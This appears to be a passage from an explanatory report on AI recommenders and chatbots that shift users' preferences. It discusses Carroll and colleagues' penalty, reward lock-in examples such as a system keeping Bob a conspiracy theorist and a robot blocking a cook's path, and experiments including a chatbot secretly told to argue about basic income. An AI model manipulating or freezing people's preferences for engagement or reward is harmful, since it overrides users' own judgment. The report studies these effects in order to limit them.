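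In this world, a shift in taste does change what people pick, so the shift can affect the penalty. For example, suppose the recommender has moved a user to 270 degrees by a step at which the user's natural tastes would have been at 80. If the user picks an item at 270 degrees, it is worth 1 by current tastes, −0.77 by initial tastes and −0.98 by natural tastes, a total of −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130 degrees and picked an item there, the values would be 1, 1 and 0.64, a total of 2.64.

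Carroll and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train recommenders that each chose from six possible slates. Half were myopic, meaning they counted only the reward at the current step. The others had a long horizon, with the reward at each later step counting 0.99 times as much as the reward at the step before. The researchers trained each kind with and without the penalty.

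### Results with the true users

In the first test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues computed the penalty from the users' true dynamics. This let them test whether the penalty works separately from whether anyone can estimate it. The scores are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
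|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, from 5.71 to 7.49, by shifting users' preferences toward 270 degrees and concentrating them there. Judged by their initial preferences, these users got almost nothing from what they chose, and by their natural preferences they would on balance have disliked it. The myopic recommender has no incentive to invest in changing users' preferences, but it still shifted them in the same direction, less strongly.

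With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts. Its Initial score exceeded its Current score, so users chose items they would have liked slightly more with their initial preferences than with their current ones.

The myopic recommender gained less from the penalty, reaching a sum of 12.90 compared with 16.05 for the long-horizon one. Carroll and colleagues describe its behavior as "somewhat arbitrary" because it pursues the penalized score greedily at each step. Preserving someone's tastes seems to require planning, as changing them does.

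The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is less than the unpenalized myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues say this protection comes "at the slight expense" of engagement, which understates the loss. Simulated engagement isn't comparable with time spent in a real app, but the team at Kuaishou thought a gain of about a third of one percent was worth reporting. A lighter penalty would presumably reduce engagement less, but Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight, so their results don't show how much protection a platform could get if it accepted, say, a 5% loss.

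The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum in the last column, so their high scores there mainly confirm that the training worked. The plots of users' tastes are better evidence that the penalty does something sensible. They show the unpenalized long-horizon recommender gathering users in one small region, and the penalized one leaving them nearer to where they started or would have gone. The experiment can't settle whether that is better for the users, since nothing in the simulation makes one direction on the circle more worthwhile than another.

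### Results with learned users

A real platform would not know how its users' tastes change, and it shouldn't find out by letting a manipulative recommender interact with them. In the second test, Carroll and colleagues therefore learned the user models from logged data, as a platform would have to. They generated 10,000 sessions of 10 steps each, trained the models on 7,500 of them and kept the rest for checking.

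The first test measured the accuracy of the estimates. On the held-out sessions, the model predicted users' next tastes almost as well as exact inference using the true dynamics. This was true even when the assumed rule for how users make choices was moderately wrong, though larger errors in the rule made the predictions worse. The model also forecast fairly well how the tastes of 1,000 users would drift under a random recommender, although no recommender in the logs was purely random.

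The logs did come close, however. In half of the sessions, the recommender offered an evenly mixed slate 80% of the time, the same slate that the random recommender always offers. About 40% of all the data therefore came from such slates. Carroll and colleagues arranged this to represent a platform that had already used something like the safe policy. The logs of a platform that personalizes nearly everything would contain much less evidence about natural preferences.

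Next, Carroll and colleagues used the learned model to simulate users while training a new long-horizon recommender, and to estimate the scores of all four long-horizon recommenders. In each cell below, the first number is the true score and the second is the learned model's estimate.

| Long-horizon recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
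| Trained on true users, penalized | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Trained on learned users, no penalty | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Trained on learned users, penalized | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

A recommender trained only on learned models of users reached a true sum of 15.52, just 3% below one trained on the true users. In this setting, at least, a designer could train a penalized recommender without experimenting on people.

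The learned model's estimates were too optimistic about the recommenders that did the most damage. For the unpenalized recommender trained on learned users, the model estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. For both unpenalized recommenders, the estimated Natural score was positive and the true one was negative, so a designer who relied on the model would have wrongly concluded that users' natural selves would on balance have liked what these recommenders picked. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates preserve the ranking. The model does put both penalized recommenders well above both unpenalized ones, though it swaps the order of the two penalized ones.

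Despite this kind of error, a designer would still choose correctly between a penalized recommender and an unpenalized one, but could approve a harmful recommender by releasing any that scores above a fixed threshold.

### How far the simulation carries over to people

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the experiment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not every real setting would lead it to do so. The second peak at 270 degrees guarantees that the recommender benefits from moving users. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this penalty can reduce how far a recommender moves users when it benefits from moving them and the user model is good enough. It doesn't measure how often recommenders benefit from moving users in real settings.

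The simulated users are also simpler than people in ways that help the method. Their tastes depend on the slates they see and on what they expect to see next, whereas real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world. A simulated user has to pick something from every slate and can't stop using the system. The model that estimates their tastes mostly uses the correct choice rule, because the same team wrote the rule the users follow. Carroll and colleagues expect the method to need much more data, and more varied data, for real users.

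A recent test gives some idea of how hard the prediction step is with real customers. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used records from a large Asian shopping platform that had compared two ways of ranking products in a controlled experiment. They ran the same comparison on simulated shoppers and scored each simulator by how much of the real difference in click rates it reproduced, with 100% being a perfect score.

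| Simulator | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' own simulator | 71% |
| Four other simulators designed for shopping or app use | 2% to 30% |
| Small general language model (Qwen3.5-2B) | 0.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 158% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 215% |

The simulator that Zhao and colleagues trained on real shopping sessions came closest, but it still underestimated the effect by more than a quarter. The two large general models overestimated it, which suggests that more capable models aren't automatically better calibrated. This is one experiment on one pair of ranking methods, and it didn't include the user model from the 2022 paper.

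Predicting clicks is also easier than calculating the penalty, because a company can observe clicks and find out afterwards how wrong a simulator was. The penalty depends on people's tastes, which nobody can check, and on what those tastes would have been in a history that never took place. A simulator that reproduces 20% of a recommender's effect on clicks would probably also miss much of its effect on tastes, and the penalty would then be too small.

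### What has happened to the idea since

Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on real users, or a report of a platform using it, in 2025 or 2026, but researchers have taken up parts of it. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates how preferences develop under recommenders, which corresponds to the monitoring step. Its simulated users are language models, each with a fixed profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that changes with new recommendations, so that the user can develop new interests without losing the old ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the 2022 paper as background and considers whole populations instead of single users.

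The closest relative of the penalty is a proposal by Kanwal and Tran, who call it "bounded influence". They also compare a person's preferences under a given system with those under a baseline system. But they measure the gap between the preferences themselves, at every step t:

gap(t) = d(average preferences under the system, average preferences under the baseline)

Here d is a distance that the designer chooses. A system is acceptable only if the gap stays within a fixed limit at every step and the sum of the gaps over the whole period stays within a second fixed limit. The first condition is meant to prevent sudden changes and the second to prevent large cumulative ones.

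This avoids the failure in the true-crime example, where the full push opens gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 after the first, second, third and fourth weeks, for a total of 10. A budget of 5 would rule out that push, even though the user watches the same videos either way. A push half as strong would total exactly 5 and be allowed.

A budget also prevents a recommender from exceeding the influence its designer allows, however much engagement it would gain. The 2022 objective permits any shift that brings enough engagement to offset the penalty. Kanwal and Tran also leave the choice of baseline open. They write that minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that the fair comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, who also changes what students want. They have not tested the proposal, even in simulation, and it would need the same estimates of hidden preferences as the penalty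 does.

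## What happens if people are compared with their starting preferences?

The simplest baseline for a person's preferences is what they wanted when the system started running. In the true-crime example, that is a taste of 2. Suppose each week's penalty is the gap between the user's taste that week and 2. If the system does nothing, the taste rises to 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and the total penalty over four weeks is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5. If the system pushes by −0.5 every week, it cancels the rise, so the taste stays at 2 and the total penalty is 0.

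The system therefore loses points for leaving the user alone, and it can avoid the loss by stopping the user's preferences from changing. This is the same interference as in the sushi belt example, except that the system preserves the user's taste instead of a dish.

Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help. The table gives four-week totals for three policies, with engagement again equal to the user's taste.

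| Policy | Engagement | Penalty | Total at weight 0.5 | Total at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full push (+1) | 23 | 15 | 15.5 | −7 |
| No push | 13 | 5 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Cancelling push (−0.5) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The full push scores highest at any weight below 1, and the cancelling push scores highest at any weight above 1. At exactly 1, all three policies score 8, so leaving the user alone is never the single best policy. With a differently shaped penalty, the best policy could produce a rise in between, but that rise would match the user's own 0.5 a week only by coincidence, because the formula doesn't depend on how the user would have changed if left alone.

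### Interference with people

A student might start university planning to become a lawyer, take a geology course to fill a gap in her timetable, and want to be a geologist by spring. A study assistant that is scored against her starting preferences would be penalized as her plans changed. It could limit the penalty by suggesting law internships whenever she asked about field trips.

A man who grew up in a strict sect might start to doubt it after long talks with his sister. If his news feed recorded his preferences while he was devout and is penalized when they change, it could reduce the penalty by showing him sermons and leaving out stories by former members. This could happen even if the designers had no view about the sect, because the penalty would favor whatever he believed when his preferences were recorded.

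People's preferences normally change as they age. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. After making a choice, people also often place more value on the option they chose and less on the one they rejected, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. A user's own choices could therefore increase a penalty that measures change from their starting preferences.

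In their 2022 recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce "a system that actively tries to keep the user preferences static". They use this baseline only in combination with engagement and natural preferences, so their simulations don't show how much interference it would cause alone. One result faintly suggests some interference: users of their penalized long-horizon recommender picked items that suited their initial preferences better than the preferences they would have developed naturally. But this is weak evidence, because natural preferences are also more spread out and so harder to match.

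### Judging everything by the first preferences

A related approach, which needs no separate penalty, is for the system to learn what the person wants at the start and judge everything that happens later by those preferences. The 2022 objective becomes this approach if all the weight goes on initial preferences, because only the Initial score is left. The approach is attractive because the objective ignores any later change in what the person wants, so the system might seem to have no incentive to cause or prevent one.

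Carroll and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that this is wrong. They use a dynamic-reward model (in full, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the outside world.
- **Θ**, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, covers whatever affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
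- **A**, the actions open to the system.
- **T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)**, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the system's action.
- **R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)**, the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to an event.

This model gives each event a value for every θ, including those the person isn't in at the time, whereas an ordinary model gives each event only one value. For example, a sober person can have firm views on what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk, and may disagree with those views when drunk.

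The designer then has to decide whose ratings to add up. Two of the options are:

real-time reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

initial reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Real-time reward rates each step by the person's preferences at that step, while initial reward rates every step by the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues call a setting "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every set of preferences (θ) the person could come to have. In such a setting, choosing an objective means choosing which of those preferences to judge policies by.

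### What happens to Bob

Bob, the man who might become a conspiracy theorist, can be in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he is influenced at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to natural. Natural Bob rates the content at −100 and influenced Bob rates it at +100, and each would give the same rating for times when he is in the other state. If doing nothing again counts as zero, the initial reward over ten steps is:

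| Bob's state at the start | Content at every step | Doing nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −1,000 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Influenced | +1,000 | 0 | Show content at every step |

If Bob starts out natural, using his starting preferences is a clear improvement on real-time reward, which favored influencing him. If he starts out influenced, the system keeps him that way, although he would return to natural after one step if the system did not influence him. Carroll and colleagues use "reward lock-in" for cases like this, where a system unnaturally keeps a person valuing things in one way.

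Now suppose there is a small chance at each step that Bob gives up his conspiracy beliefs anyway, perhaps because a friend persuades him. He then rates the content at −100, but his new rating doesn't count, because the objective still uses the +100 he gave as a conspiracy theorist. The system therefore shows him the content again and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist.

Keeping Bob influenced is a by-product, since the system gets its points for showing the content. In other settings, a system can gain directly from preventing a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe such a case in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person enjoys one of two jobs, putting onions in pots or delivering plates, and doing a job makes them like it more. Their taste for onions is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each onion they put in a pot moves θ halfway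 to 1, and each plate they deliver halves it.

Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates and the team's score. They wander across the kitchen, find nothing to do and think of dropping an onion in a pot on the way back. If they do, θ rises to 0.5 and they may want to keep working with onions. Their starting preferences give a bonus point for delivering a plate but none for adding an onion, so the change would lower the reward measured by those preferences. The robot can therefore gain by blocking their way to the onions. Carroll and colleagues reason through this example but do not test it in an experiment.

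Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot. It learns the current preferences of a user named Charlie, then trains on long simulated conversations scored by those preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later.

Carroll and colleagues think several existing training methods resemble initial reward, at least under simplifying assumptions. One such method is to ask users in advance what they want and then train a language model over long conversations to provide it. Some researchers deliberately freeze the model of a person's preferences to remove the incentive to change those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* finds a similar assumption in personalized assistants, which take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target. Initial reward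 can also move people away from their starting preferences. For example, a man may dream of being a poet but hate the life once he has it.

### Why asking again may not help

Asking Bob again every month and retraining the system on his answers won't help if the system has kept influencing him all month. He will say he still wants the content, so the new preference model will be the same as the old one, and the system will keep showing him the content. Better interviewing wouldn't solve the problem either, because Bob's answer is honest.

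Carroll and colleagues also work out the extreme case, in which the system updates to Bob's current preferences at every step and plans ahead with them. It still keeps an influenced Bob influenced, but leaves a natural Bob alone. So constant updating stops the system from influencing him again once he has returned to his natural state. Monthly updating may not, because the system could have weeks to influence him again before the next interview.

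The mathematical structure of Bob's case doesn't determine whether the system should let him go, though the answer may seem obvious. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same structure, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. If the trainer records her initial preferences when she is tired, maximizing initial reward means never nudging her. If it records them when she is energized, it always nudges her, which many people would welcome. No objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can both follow Diana's energized preferences when she is tired and disregard Bob's influenced preferences.

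### When this baseline may be good enough

As with physical surroundings, a designer can record people's starting preferences once and doesn't have to predict what would have happened otherwise. Users can also check the record and correct it.

Sometimes a person wants to protect their starting preference. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. They leave open which request the assistant should follow, but an assistant that always followed her latest request could never do what she first asked.

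They also compare initial reward to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to future ones. The comparison fits best when the system keeps updating its record of a person's preferences, because the person's aims can change after they are recorded.

This baseline probably works best in short interactions, where preferences would change little anyway. Suppose the system in the true-crime example gets the same reward whatever the user likes, but loses 1 point for each week it steers the user, because its recommendations are then slightly worse. With a penalty weight of 1, if the system runs for one week, steering would reduce the penalty by 0.5 points but lose 1 point of reward, so the system leaves the user alone. Over four weeks, steering every week reduces the penalty by 5 points and loses 4 points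 of reward, so the system does better by interfering.

Researchers can measure how stable a recorded preference is over a short time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs.

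Most of this doesn't look like steady drift. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, the agreement between a person's models fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). But people differed widely. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable, models trained on one session tended to get worse at predicting later answers, significantly so in three of four tests. These were moral judgments by people who had stayed with a demanding study, so the figures may not apply to tastes in videos.

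The study wasn't designed to change anyone's mind, yet a penalty based on the first session would have counted all these differences as change. Keswani and colleagues add that choices alone can't show which differences matter. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean they were tired or had worked out what they cared about.

The way a question is asked can also affect which preference a person reports. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favored a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the odds were the same. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A designer who records starting preferences with one kind of question and checks them later with another could therefore find a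 shift in someone whose preferences haven't changed.

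## What would people have come to want without the system?

A baseline can allow for natural change by comparing people with how they would be now if the system had not influenced them. In the true-crime example, this baseline rises along with the user's taste, so a system that leaves the user alone gets no penalty. A system that cancels the rise keeps the user's taste 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 below the baseline, which adds up to a penalty of 5. The full push gets a penalty of 10. With a penalty weight of 2, the totals are 13 for leaving the user alone, −2 for cancelling the rise and 3 for the full push. Leaving the user alone is the best policy at any weight above 1, whereas it was never the single best policy with the starting taste as the baseline.

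The example assumes that the taste would have risen by 0.5 a week without the system. Nobody can observe this for a real person, and estimating it requires first deciding what "without the system" means.

### Different ideas of doing nothing

Researchers have proposed several definitions of natural change. In each, the designer picks a reference policy, π₀, that stands for the system doing nothing, and predicts the person's tastes under it:

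natural taste at time t = expected uₜ if π₀ had run instead of the system

The preferences people would have developed without the system are an inaction baseline, like the one for a robot. A robot can do nothing by standing still, but it is less clear what doing nothing means for a recommender.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) use a random recommender as a stand-in for an ideal, "omniscient" user who can take in all content. Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead give the system a "do nothing" action.

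In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest simulating how preferences would develop under a default policy the designer trusts. If no simulation is good enough, the designer can write down a rule for how preferences usually drift or, as a last resort, hold them fixed, which brings back the problems of using starting preferences as the baseline. Another option is the human tutor that Kanwal and Tran suggest for educational systems.

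| Reference | What replaces the system | What still influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | Direct access to everything | All the content that exists |
| Random recommender | Items picked at random | The mix of content in the catalog |
| No action | Nothing | Friends, news, other apps |
| Trusted default policy | A system the designer considers safe | That system |
| Assumed drift | A rule for how tastes usually change | Whatever shaped the people the rule describes |
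| Human reference | A tutor, or someone else in the same role | That person |

The choice of baseline can change the penalty a great deal. In the true-crime example, the full push takes the user's taste to 8 by week four, which is 4 above where it would be with no action. If the baseline is a random feed with so little true crime that the taste would rise by only 0.25 a week, to 3, the gap is 5. If the baseline is a trusted default, such as an older recommender that pushes half as hard, the taste would have reached 6, and the gap is 2.

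The ideal user is the hardest of these to make sense of. This user can take in everything, and no recommender picks what they see. Someone who had watched every true-crime video and every gardening video might develop tastes that no real person would have, with or without a recommender. The ideal is therefore closer to a standard for well-informed choice than to a forecast. A random feed approximates it only roughly at best, because its users see only a handful of items.

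A human reference is easier to measure, since researchers can hire the humans. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The AI was nearly three times as effective at raising real money for Save the Children. If a professional canvasser's influence is normal for this setting, nearly two-thirds of the AI's influence counts as excess. But the size of the excess depends on which humans the designer picks and the conditions of the comparison. In another experiment in the paper, coached expert persuaders could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length.

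### Why a random feed is still an influence

A random feed has one advantage: nobody has designed it to make users easier to satisfy. But it still shows them content, which can change their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues simulated ten types of user and ten types of article, with users becoming more interested in whatever topics they saw. Even a random policy caused some drift in their tastes. The drift was faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happens when a recommender predicts well.

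The drift follows from the assumption that seeing a topic affects people's interest in it, so it isn't evidence about real people. But the assumption is hard to avoid here, because if exposure had no such effect, recommenders would have much less power over tastes and a penalty would have little to prevent. And if exposure does affect interest, a random feed also changes what people want. The simulated users in the 2022 paper drifted even under evenly mixed slates, and the penalty treated that drift as natural.

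How a random feed changes people's preferences depends on the catalog. If 30% of a platform's videos are true crime, so is about 30% of a random feed. Creators have a reason to make what the recommender promotes, so a platform that has promoted true crime for years may have much more of it in its catalog. A baseline built on that random feed would then include this effect of the old recommender as if it were natural.

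A baseline with a random feed also leaves the rest of the app unchanged. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions a system picks from its "interaction structure", meaning how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control this structure. If an app plays the next video automatically in both the real world and the baseline, the penalty doesn't count any effect autoplay has on what people want, however large.

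Real people would probably also give up on a random feed before long, so the baseline describes someone who keeps watching a feed that almost nobody would choose to watch. A random baseline doesn't work at all for a chatbot, because random replies would be useless. The designer has to choose another baseline, such as the same chatbot with different instructions.

### When the alternative is another app

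If a platform actually shows nothing, its users will do something else. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more on offline activities, such as watching TV alone and socializing with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarized and reported higher well-being.

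Without Facebook, people in this experiment watched more television and spent more time with friends, so the fall in polarization is the combined effect of everything that changed. The experiment also suggests that people don't automatically replace one platform with another, though it covered only four weeks in 2018. Someone who gives up one short-video app today can open a very similar one, so a newer experiment might find more switching.

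Switching matters because a baseline that includes it can miss a system's influence. Suppose two apps both give the full push toward true crime, and the user has time for only one. The user picks the first, and after four weeks the taste is 8. Without the first app, the user would have picked the second and the taste would also have been 8, so the first app's penalty is 0. If the user had picked the second app, its penalty would have been 0 for the same reason. Each company could truthfully report that its product made no difference, even though the taste would have been 4 with neither app.

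Comparing with a world that has neither app gives the more sensible gap of 4. But when people use several apps, this baseline penalizes a harmless app for changes in their preferences that a pushier rival caused. It also requires each company to predict what people would want if the whole industry did not exist.

### When everyone else uses the system too

In the true-crime example, friends who keep talking about the subject may be what raises the user's taste. Suppose they talk about it because the same app recommends it to them, and this accounts for 0.4 of the weekly rise of 0.5. There are then two inaction baselines:

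| | Weekly rise | Taste after four weeks | Gap from the full push |
|---|---|---|---|
| System off for this user only | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| System off for everyone | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Under the first baseline, any effect the system has on a person through their friends counts as natural change. Each user's friends are users too, so the system could shift the tastes of a whole town while every individual penalty misses part of the shift. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on a social network in which automated agents encouraged cooperation only between certain pairs of people, yet cooperation increased across the network. They conclude that when people's preferences develop together, designers can't treat alignment as a separate problem for each user.

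The second baseline is better in principle, but it gets harder to describe the longer such systems have been around. It would have to leave out songs that became popular through recommendations, news stories that editors chose because they would spread, and slang that people learned from videos. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Kanwal and Tran cite, argued that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values. Someone who grew up with recommenders might have developed different values and tastes without them, and nobody has a record of those to start from.

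Even for a single user, a designer has to choose when the inaction begins. Someone who has used a recommender for ten years might have different preferences now if it had never existed than if it had stopped last month. Bob's preferences would be the same either way, because he returns to his natural state after one step. Experiments can investigate whether this is also true of real people.

### What a control group can estimate

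A randomized experiment randomly assigns some people to get the system and others to go without it. The people without it show how tastes develop in its absence, so no theory of how tastes change is needed. The experimenters still have to decide what the control group gets instead, which amounts to choosing π₀. In the experiments here, the alternatives were no Facebook, a chronological feed or an ordinary chatbot.

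A control group removes errors that a before-and-after comparison of the same people would leave in. The news changes during a study, and people who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the next time. Repeated questions may also make people think harder about a subject. These influences affect both groups about equally, so they cancel out when the groups are compared.

The difference is an average, however, and the penalty is about individuals. For one person, the effect of a system is

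effect on person i = uᵢ with the system − uᵢ without it

and an experiment reveals only one of the two terms for each person. Suppose everyone's natural taste is 4, and the system moves half of its users to 6 and the other half to 2. Both groups then average 4, so the estimated effect is 0, although every user has moved by 2. Comparing the spread within each group would catch this. But suppose that half the people would naturally have been at 2 and half at 6, and the system swaps them. The two groups then look identical in every respect, although everyone in one of them has moved by 4.

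Researchers can better approximate the effect on an individual by estimating it for smaller groups, such as women over 50 who watch the news, but the estimates soon become too noisy. In the chatbot experiment described below, the standard error with 2,566 people was 0.018, roughly half the effect. For a subgroup one-tenth as large, it would be about 0.057, well above the effect.

A control group also can't supply the penalty during training, because it measures a system's effects only after people have used the system. It could help to test the simulators that do supply the penalty. Zhao and colleagues tested simulated shoppers against the real difference in clicks between two ranking methods, and a platform could do the same with the real difference in people's survey answers. A simulator that got the average wrong would fail this test, but passing it wouldn't confirm the simulator's predictions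 for individuals.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and changed the order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

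Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test both turning the algorithm on for chronological users and turning it off for algorithmic users. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
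| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. On an index of all the political questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this effect. It moved the index by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero.

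Gauthier and colleagues think the main reason is that people start following accounts the algorithm shows them, especially those of conservative activists, and keep following them afterwards. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Switching back to the chronological feed would therefore not restore the feed they had before.

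An inaction baseline is how people would be if the system had never influenced them. If a platform forms a control group by switching off its recommender for some users today, it learns how people would be if the system stopped now, because those users may still carry years of its influence. To estimate the inaction baseline, the platform would have to put people in the control group when they first join.

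The evidence for this reading has gaps. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't change the results, but the groups may also differ in ways nobody measured. The study didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Nobody recorded the political views of the long-time algorithm users before they first saw it, so the algorithm may never have changed those views.

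Gauthier and colleagues point to a large study from the 2020 US election, in which replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In a 2018 experiment, deactivating Facebook did reduce polarization. The results may differ because deactivation also removes the accounts a person already follows, although the two studies took place in different election years. If that explanation is right, the measured influence depends on whether the baseline is Facebook without the algorithm or no Facebook at all, and a designer who used the first baseline would conclude that Facebook had no influence on polarization.

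A chronological feed also has a slant. On X, news organizations accounted for about 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, so a designer who takes the chronological feed as the default treats a feed with much more news as natural. Most participants' contacts were presumably still using the algorithm, so the estimate excludes any influence that reached people through their contacts, because it affected both groups.

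Comparing feeds alone would not have revealed any of these effects on people. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study of Twitter's 2016 introduction of its algorithm, which found that the algorithm already favored right-wing content. That finding concerns what users saw and doesn't show what they came to think.

### A chatbot that argued in passing

Chatbots raise the same question in a different form, because they can bring up a subject in the middle of a conversation about something else. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the reference policy was the same chatbot without a hidden instruction. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

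- The **stealth** group had a chatbot with an instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The **control** group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The **single-conversation** group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

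Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot argued for, while one open conversation moved them 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is not statistically significant.

The stealth chatbot had few chances to present its arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned in a conversation. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, and by the end that share had risen to 60%. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations suggested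 more openings for the subject had more than twice as many conversations containing the arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

All three groups received the new features. If the news story itself changed anyone's mind about basic income, it did so in every group, so comparing the groups can't reveal it. The same goes for whatever an ordinary chatbot does to people's views over three months. The experiment estimates what the hidden instruction added. That is the right comparison for a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, but it provides little evidence about how people would think if they had never used a chatbot.

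The experiment also shows that an average can easily hide influence. The chatbot pushed supporters of basic income to oppose it and opponents to support it, so average support could have stayed about the same even if everyone's view changed. Velez and colleagues could measure the effect because they knew which way the chatbot was pushing each person and counted movement in that direction as positive. An outside researcher who didn't know about the instruction could compare average support in the two groups and find almost no difference.

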